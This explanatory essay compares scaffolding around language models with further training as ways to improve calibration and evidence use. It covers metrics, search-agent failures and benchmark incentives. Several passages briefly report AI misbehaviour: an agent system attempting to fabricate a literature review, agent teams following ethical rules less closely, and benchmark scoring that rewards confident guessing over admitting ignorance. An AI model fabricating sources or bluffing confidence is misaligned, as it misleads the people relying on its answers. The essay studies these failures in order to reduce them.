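# Scaffolding or training: how to make language models calibrated and responsive to evidence

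## Calibration, evidence use and the two places to intervene

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People increasingly use these models to answer factual questions and carry out research, but the models give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, and they often use evidence poorly even when they have it. Engineers can address either weakness by building scaffolding around the model, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or by training the model further. Researchers disagree about which approach works better, and for what purposes.

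European food law provides an example of the first weakness. Regulation (EU) No 10/2011 covers plastics that touch food. As first published, one clause did not require a test with simulant D2, a liquid that stands in for fatty food; the official correction makes the test mandatory. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), researchers asked five models about this clause without providing any documents, and all five said the test was not mandatory. This was one of 59 such questions, which produced 295 answers in total. The models committed to one version of the text in 127 answers, and in 57 of those (45%) they chose the erroneous one. They admitted not knowing in only one answer, and most of the others matched neither version.

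The second weakness appears in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), which traces five failed runs of a search agent by hand. A search agent is a system in which a model writes its own queries, opens pages and then answers. For one question, the agent found the right web page and fetched the section containing the correct answer, "Red", but replied "white".

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers match its accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show with an example that a model can be calibrated without discriminating. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence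 of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap in each group, weighted by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

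AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all right–wrong pairs

Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. The Brier score responds to both properties. It takes the stated probability q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared distance, so that lower is better:

Brier = mean of (q − a)²

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B gives 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Its ECE is also 0. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties,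 which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.81. Model B's Brier score is also better, at 0.15.

Only Model B helps someone decide which answers to check. If they accept only the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the error rate drops from 40% to 10%, but they also set aside 15 of the 60 correct answers.

A third model could rank its answers exactly as B does but give confidences of 99% and 80% where B gives 90% and 30%. Its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its ECE would rise to about 0.30 and its Brier score to 0.28, worse than Model A's. This fault is the easier one to fix from outside the model, because a calibration layer (a function fitted after training, of which temperature scaling is the best-known kind) only has to map each confidence to a new value.

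A model with weak discrimination may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. It had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. They report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

Real systems show the same split between the two properties. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from short passages, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed. It got 63.0% right. They then took a confidence for its answers from several sources:

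| Source of confidence | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Linear probe on the model's last layer | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The model's stated confidence is useless on every measure, scoring roughly what it would if the model said 100% each time. Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than anything else in the table, but they are almost as badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues' explanation is that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives the words a probability near 100% by the time it writes them out. The probe, by contrast, has a respectable ECE, but a constant 63% would have scored 0.23 on the Brier measure, so the probe seems to have learned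 little beyond the average accuracy.

### Three readings of confidence

As the table suggests, "the model's confidence" is ambiguous. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for measuring it by whether they use the model's words, the probabilities the model assigns to those words, or the agreement among repeated answers.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, which anyone can do with any model. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model a question with its own earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the scale. But the reply may carry no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for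 a bare percentage, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Those models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

Confidence can also be computed from token probabilities. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives two standard ways to turn these probabilities into a confidence. One multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 yield 0.65. Longer answers tend to score lower just because they are longer, a problem that averaging reduces. The other, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True". Neither method can be used on models that don't expose their token probabilities, which include many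 proprietary ones, as *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) points out.

A model's stated confidence is itself made of tokens, which have their own probabilities. A model that writes "95" may have given "85" nearly the same chance, but that information is lost when only the written number is used. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers this information by averaging over the probabilities of the digits. With Qwen3-32B, this raised AUROC by 0.9 points over the stated number and by 4.7 points over ordinary token probabilities.

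Measuring output consistency requires no access to the model's internals. One asks the same question repeatedly, with a full run each time, then groups equivalent answers and counts how often the most common one appears. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines consistency with stated confidence. It draws four answers to most questions, keeps the majority answer, and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Consistency cannot catch a mistake the model has learned well, because the model will repeat it. Different models can share a mistake, as five did on simulant D2, so the obvious remedy of asking another model can also fail.

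Yona and colleagues use a separate standard, based on consistency. They call a model's uncertainty faithful when the uncertainty it expresses matches its chance of giving a conflicting answer if asked again. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about simulant D2, and expresses certainty each time, would pass that test. Those answers would still worsen its calibration, which compares confidence with how often answers are correct.

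Researchers have not settled which reading of a model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews the conflicting findings. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token confidence for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The 2026 paper finds that the best reading can change with how researchers measure, even when the answers stay the same. Any claim that a model "knows what it knows" therefore depends on which reading was used.

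### Four steps of evidence use

A model that can look things up has to notice that it needs evidence, find it, weigh it against what it remembers from training, and revise its answer. Each step can fail while the others work. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, compress the sequence into two factors:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

Because the factors multiply, four steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed together only 66% of the time. The formula leaves out answers that come straight from memory, which are common. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model with no search tools and four attempts at each question answered 44.5% of the questions it was given from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a system used its sources.

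The two weaknesses are linked because noticing that information is missing depends on confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that a model without a usable measure of its own uncertainty cannot tell when to search, so it will search needlessly or fail to search when it should. The five models that got EU law wrong had no search tool, but they admitted ignorance in only one of 295 answers, so a search policy would have had very little to act on. Models also fail to notice that information is still missing after a search. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about a company's fundraising for which the retrieved text covered the company's year but didn't mention fundraising. The model assumed that there had been none, when it should have said that it could not answer.

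A good query is not enough if the agent doesn't open the right pages. In another run in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid, and three of the four web pages with the evidence appeared in the agent's results. The agent instead opened two sections of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". An agent in *OpenResearcher* (2026) searched 64 times without opening a single page. The question was about the Ghanaian highlife artist Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, but the agent named Tyler, The Creator, with 55% confidence, based on a 35th album that does not exist.

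Estimates of how often this step is at fault vary widely. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on the same 830 questions and checked, for each failure, whether the agent had ever found a document sufficient for the answer. Five of the agents had found no such document in 51.6% to 64.1% of their failures. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence was missing in only 22.8% of 1,243 failed searches. Much of the gap probably comes from which failures each study included. Liu, Zhu and colleagues included runs that broke off without an answer. When they left those out, the share for Kimi K2.6, a model that both teams tested, fell from 48.0% to 24.4%. Liang and colleagues examined only runs that reached an answer, and excluded those in which the search tool itself kept the evidence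 from the agent. Results also depend on the benchmark. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp to the exploration stage, before the agent had a reliable direction, and finds that different stages dominate on other benchmarks.

A document given to a model may contradict what the model remembers. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflict between documents and from conflict within the model's own memory, which shows when rewording a question changes the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a measurement by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which the model's memory was right in 47.4% of the cases where it disagreed with retrieved text, so a fixed rule of always trusting one or the other would fail in about half of those conflicts.

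In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had got right without help, and dates on the documents did little to prevent this. A document can also lower accuracy without contradicting the model. *Not One Belief* (2026) took questions that four models had been answering correctly and inserted one retrieved sentence that did not contain the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 78% for two of the models, 65% for another and 30% for the last.

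Revising is the hardest step to observe, because a model that keeps its old answer may never have found anything better. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) isolates this step by taking a wrong answer that the model gave without evidence, putting it back into the conversation (as a hedged guess, a confident answer, or the claim of an insistent user), and then supplying the evidence directly. *Not One Belief* uses a lighter version of this test, and revision goes fairly well. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 90 of 111 wrong answers, compared with 20 of 330 for sentences that did not. Agents seem to do worse in long searches. In *LiveBrowseComp*, agents that retrieved supporting evidence used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The two measures differ, but a single sentence in a short exchange is plainly easier to use than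 a long trail of search results.

One run in *SearchAuditor* shows revision failing step by step. The question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. Early on, the agent considered 1729, which is famous as the smallest number with two such sums, but ruled it out because it is not a cube. Its searches turned up no example. It then speculated that quiz writers use "cube number" loosely, searched for pages about 1729, and gave 1729 as its answer.

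*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging a model's change of answer by the support available at the time. Whether the new answer is right would be an unfair test, since good evidence sometimes points the wrong way and a baseless claim is sometimes true. By the proposed standard, a model that gives way to an insistent user with no argument has made a mistake even if the user is correct.

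### Where the scaffold ends and training begins

A model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how it responds to any text, and developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, those answers are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way to train models to reason, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the guess has any chance of being right.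 For this reason, Damani and colleagues add the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, to the reward. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated uncertainty and that the later stages degrade it.

The underlying model is the language model inside a system after all of its training. The scaffold is everything around the model that changes its inputs, its outputs or the number of times the system calls it, without changing its weights. A training-time intervention changes the weights to alter how the model answers, handles uncertainty or uses evidence. Yona and colleagues make the same distinction. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that splits each question into clues, searches for each clue separately, and gives the agent the best results before the agent takes its first action. Accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose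 from 83.1% to 90.5% on a benchmark of difficult searches, without retraining the agent or the search engine.

Some methods are hard to classify as scaffolding or training. A probe is a small classifier, often one linear formula, that researchers fit to a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) to predict whether an answer is right. Fitting a probe is training in the ordinary sense, but the underlying model would write the same text without it, so a probe counts as scaffolding. Using such internal signals as a reward, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026), counts as training because the reward changes the model's weights.

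A separately trained verifier counts as scaffolding for the same reason, however large it is. The verifier in Damani and colleagues' table is as large as the model it judges, and they note that training and running both is expensive. Lu and colleagues trained a small component that passes only the relevant passages to a model with frozen weights, and average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Results like these support working from outside the model, but they don't show that training is unnecessary, since someone had to train the component that selects the passages.

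Adapters count as training, though a literal reading of the rule might suggest otherwise. An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while the original ones stay frozen. In the common low-rank form, the network uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. This is training because the model computes with the sum, which developers can merge into a single matrix and ship as part of an ordinary model.

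The same technique can also be either scaffolding or training, depending on how its result is used. Sampling a model ten times and reporting how often the answers agree is scaffolding. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* instead aims to fine-tune the model to state that level of agreement in a single reply.

Weight updates made during use cause the most confusion, because many researchers call scaffolding "inference-time" and training "training-time", which suggests that the difference is one of timing. A system might take a few training steps on the documents it has just retrieved, answer the question, and then discard the new weights. This is training because it changes the weights, even if only for seconds, while pasting the same documents into the prompt is scaffolding.

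## The case for building around an unchanged model

Advocates of scaffolding think the underlying model can stay as it is, provided something outside it decides when its answers are good enough to use. The simplest version is a wrapper that takes the model's confidence and calculates the expected value of answering, asking the user a question, gathering more information, or deferring. Whoever deploys the wrapper decides how heavily to weigh a mistake, so it might release an uncertain answer in a pub quiz but withhold the same answer in a legal opinion. One developer who tried this reported that the model deferred when its confidence was low and did better on the questions it answered, but published no figures or equations. The case for the design therefore depends on more general arguments and on evidence that other researchers gathered for other purposes.

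### The signal is already there

A wrapper around an unchanged model can only use the model's confidence if that confidence is informative. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this in pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When a question came with lettered options, the probabilities that the larger models gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were right. The format mattered a good deal, and replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. For open questions, they had each model estimate P(True), the probability that its own answer was correct. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

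They also fine-tuned models to predict whether the original model would get a question right, before it had produced any answer. Such a predictor counts as scaffolding, like a separately trained verifier. A predictor trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was only 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. But it did respond to evidence. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance of a right answer. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the prediction rose to 78%, although the predictor had been trained only on questions without added context.

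In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why pretraining should produce such a signal. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the consistency of its answers as its confidence. They counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, so they were testing calibration over meanings. In more than 650 evaluations, on four sets of maths and factual questions, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones.

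Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. It would predict better if it moved some probability away from every phrasing of that answer. Training ought to find such a simple improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. The explanation also assumes that training finds all such improvements, which requires the model to encode, before it writes a word, how likely it is to reach each answer. They tested this requirement on maths problems by training small adapters to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated.

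By the same reasoning, the signal should fail when a model works through a problem step by step, because it can't predict its answer in advance. Pretrained models did become miscalibrated on maths when they reasoned first. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a weak plurality. The signal should also fail after reinforcement learning or training on preferences between replies, which don't reward accurate probabilities the way pretraining does. Many of the models that had been through these later stages were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on example replies left calibration fairly good, but further training on preferences damaged it.

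This is a problem for supporters of scaffolding, because the models people use have usually had such training and often reason before they answer. Their best reply is that the signal is distorted but recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by flattening its probabilities with a single temperature setting, the same one for three different evaluations. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a model's pretrained version to correct the overconfidence of its post-trained version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An even simpler correction might therefore be for a scaffold to present the model's answer as the user's when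 asking the model to judge it.

It is unclear how far this recovery can go. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that Nakkiran and colleagues studied only short, single-step answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text, and they would expect miscalibration on common human misconceptions, which are among the errors that users most need a warning about.

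### Changing facts and closed weights

Facts change more often than models are retrained. When a regulator corrects a regulation, a scaffold can add the new text to the model's context the same day, without waiting for retraining. Even after retraining, the training data may still contain the old version, as seems to have happened with simulant D2.

More training text is not an obvious remedy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Galactica, a 2022 model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, reference works and related examples. It wrote false claims in an authoritative style and made up references, and its developers withdrew the public demonstration shortly after release. The paper recommends connecting each substantive statement to an identified source, checking that the source supports it, and taking references from a bibliographic database instead of letting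 the model write them. Galactica is an old model, so its failures are weak evidence about the error rates of current ones. The advice about references still applies, because a database lookup retrieves existing titles instead of generating them.

Most users can't retrain their model. A law firm that reaches a model through a provider's interface can change little besides its prompts, documents, tools and rules for releasing an answer. Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026), in *CogniConsole*, argue that this layer, which frames the task and selects the context, has a significant influence on reliability. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) measures the effect for one commercial agent. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 11 percentage points higher than a model working in a single pass. Scaffolding and prompting contributed 9.5 points, and automatic recalculation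 of the spreadsheet added the other 1.5 by fixing six tasks that would otherwise have failed. A single unaided pass is a weak baseline, but it is roughly what a user gets without a scaffold.

But the lack of access also weakens the scaffold. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes that researchers generally not treat a model behind a chat window or programming interface as a stable, identifiable system unless the provider guarantees it. The provider may change the model without telling users, so a confidence threshold that worked last month may be wrong today. Many providers of closed models also withhold token probabilities. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves, under explicit assumptions, that a supervisor with a limited checking budget who sees only a model's text can't verify whether the model is honest about what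 it knows. Seeing the spread of the token probabilities would help the supervisor. Users can still sample repeatedly, though generating 50 answers to every question would be expensive.

The evidence is mixed at best for a stronger claim that advocates sometimes make, that these outer layers will improve as models do because stronger models will give them better confidence estimates to use. Calibration improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such relation for calibration over meanings in pretrained models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) found that methods that substantially help weaker models often do nothing for the reliability of better ones. Developers can move a scaffold to a new model without retraining anything, which is an advantage, but they have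 to test whether it still helps.

### Checks that can be measured and replaced

For many tasks, checking an answer is cheaper and more reliable than producing one. Running a program's tests takes less skill than writing the program. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, builds a scaffold around this asymmetry and gives a rule for what a check is worth:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

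Suppose a model is right 55% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 55 to 45, or 1.22. If a check accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the odds for an accepted answer are six times higher, at 7.3, which is an 88% chance of being right. A second check of the same quality raises this to 98%, but the two checks together reject 19% of right answers.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the second check accepts every wrong answer that got past the first, the chance of being right stays at 88% or falls slightly. Aksu's results also reach 98% after two checks and 99.9% after four, but they come from a simulation of models and checkers. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether real checks behave this way.

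When the correct answers later become known, an operator can estimate how often a check accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and can drop the check if the ratio of the two rates drifts towards 1. Finding one bad habit in a model's weights and removing it without disturbing anything else is much harder. Aksu prefers checks that apply a specification, such as unit tests or a machine-checked proof, because their rate of false acceptance depends on the specification and not on how persuasive the answer is.

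### The analogy with scientific institutions

Science uses peer review, replication and rules about who sees what to get fairly reliable results from people who make mistakes, want to be proved right and sometimes cheat. Aksu traces the hope of building reliable systems from unreliable parts to John von Neumann's work on automata and to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

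*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the idea to language models and argues that software can enforce such rules better than human institutions do. A human reviewer might look up an anonymous author, but an agent without access to a file cannot read it, whatever its instructions or incentives. In Waites's system, one agent drafts a document, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 small writing tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. In one case, the system was asked to write a literature review from raw search transcripts that could not support one. Over five rounds, it went from attempting to fabricate the review to refusing and proposing alternatives.

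Waites presents these as observations from a working system, not a controlled experiment. All the agents came from one model family, and the system drafted the paper under heavy human direction. The 52% also comes from the checker's own verdicts, so it shows that the check was active but not how often those verdicts were right.

The analogy may not carry over. Replication works because a second laboratory has its own instruments and blind spots, whereas agents built on one model share their training, and restricting what each of them can read doesn't change that. Organising agents into teams can also make some things worse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but followed ethical rules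 less closely. This finding concerns ethics rather than accuracy, but it shows that a group can behave less well than its members would alone. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) concludes that effective cooperation does not necessarily produce reliable collective outcomes, and calls for systematic comparison of different arrangements.

### Choosing which check to run

Checks take time and money, so a scaffold needs some way to choose among them. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) starts from what cognitive scientists call epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice without advancing the task. For example, someone solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube around to see a hidden face. This leaves the puzzle unchanged but shows them colours they couldn't have worked out by thinking about the visible face.

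They distinguish three kinds. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, for instance by searching or asking a question. It can transform evidence it already has, as when it lays a legal clause beside its official correction. Or it can probe, by changing one condition and observing what happens. To choose among the available actions, they use the standard value-of-information rule:

best action = the one with the highest (expected value of the later decision − cost of the action)

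Deciding at once counts as one of the actions and costs nothing.

Suppose a model must advise a packaging manufacturer whether the test with simulant D2 is mandatory. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 30, and declining to answer scores 0. The model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, so answering at once scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, and without more evidence the model should decline. Searching trade websites deducts 1 point, and the sites confirm the answer 90% of the time if it is right and 40% if it is wrong. If the model answers only after a confirmation, searching scores 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 30 − 1 = 1.7 on average. Opening the official corrected text deducts 3 points but gives the model the right answer, so it scores 10 − 3 = 7.

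The rule picks the official text, but only if the scaffold offers it. If web search is the only tool, the rule picks the search, and the calculation doesn't show that a better option was missing. Liu and colleagues' main point is that even perfect estimates can't rank a check the scaffold doesn't offer, so whoever designs the scaffold limits what the agent can find out. They also want the scaffold to record the pending decision, the evidence before and after each action, and the change the agent expected, so that an auditor can see whether a step helped.

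Their paper is an argument and reports no experiments, but others have tested the rule. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, without changing the model. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best of their hand-tuned baselines, including confidence thresholds.

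### What the outer parts must not depend on

The rule depends on a probability, which in most systems comes from the model. Suppose the model in the example reports 95% confidence when its real chance of being right is still 70%. Answering at once now appears to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points, more than the 7 from checking the official text. The scaffold follows the rule correctly, skips the check, and loses 2 points on average. The simpler rule in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) has the same weakness. It retrieves a document when the chance of being right afterwards, discounted for the retrieval, is at least the chance of being right without it, so it depends on a sound estimate of the chance without retrieval.

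Yona and colleagues object that although tools relieve the model of having to store every fact, a scaffold without a usable signal of the model's uncertainty is "flying blind". Even when a check produces a correct warning, it doesn't help if the model ignores it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the way a model weighs incoming evidence is learned, and differs between models and between subjects.

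The case for scaffolding holds only if the parts added around the model do not depend on the ability they are meant to replace. Some scaffolds can meet this condition. A scaffold can open the official text for every question about regulations, whatever the model's confidence, and in the example that policy is worth 7 points even when the model is badly overconfident. A program can recalculate a spreadsheet and block its release if it fails. Open-ended questions are harder because the system has to identify the authoritative document and judge whether it settles the matter, and current systems usually rely on another language model to do this.

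## The case for changing the model in training

Advocates of training argue that models guess because of how developers train and test them, and that a scaffold can only catch some of the guesses afterwards. They add that most scaffolds have the same problem, because they use language models to determine when to search or whether an answer is good enough.

### Why pretrained models make things up

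Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out the first argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors partly by the statistics of pretraining and partly by the incentives that shape models afterwards.

The statistical part compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Any language model can serve as a judge of possible replies to a question. The judge accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of wrong replies to that question, and rejects it otherwise. The test for this judge is half true replies, drawn from the kind of text the model learned from, and half wrong replies picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

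share of the model's replies that are false ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid replies ÷ wrong replies) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes replies that the judge accepts and how often such replies occur in real text.

Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the judge accepts a date only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and the judge rejects all of them, including the right one. If this happens for 20% of the people in the test, the judge rejects 20% of the true replies. True replies make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If δ is zero, the model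 must state a false birthday at least 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Turing used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

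Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because a token can cover several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues treat the miscount as a poor fit between model and task, which a better model can fix without any new facts.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real errors, such as the uncorrected clause on simulant D2, will probably make the problem worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, counted anything that appeared in the kind of text the model learned from as a fact, whether or not it was true. Under that definition, a model that repeated a published error would not have been hallucinating.

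Pretraining tends to make δ small, by the same reasoning that Nakkiran and colleagues apply to calibration over meanings. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids false statements only by making δ very large, since real text doesn't read like that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. They mean that its text should stop matching the statistics of its training text. The model's stated confidence could still match its accuracy, which is what ECE measures.

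So the theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says they aren't, because models can abstain when uncertain. Something after pretraining has to make them abstain, and the second part of the argument is about why later training has not done enough.

### Why guessing pays

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten of these and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

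Most of these tests score answers as RLVR does, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, while "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects:

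score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). The 60% guess is now worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, the guess is worth 0.2, and the model should answer.

Penalties of this kind are old, and several national exams in India use them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Stating it matters because the right confidence threshold for answering varies with the use. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. Stating it lets one model score best at every penalty, by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold it has been given.

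The 2026 version tests the incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered each question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results when the question mentioned no penalty:

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
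|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

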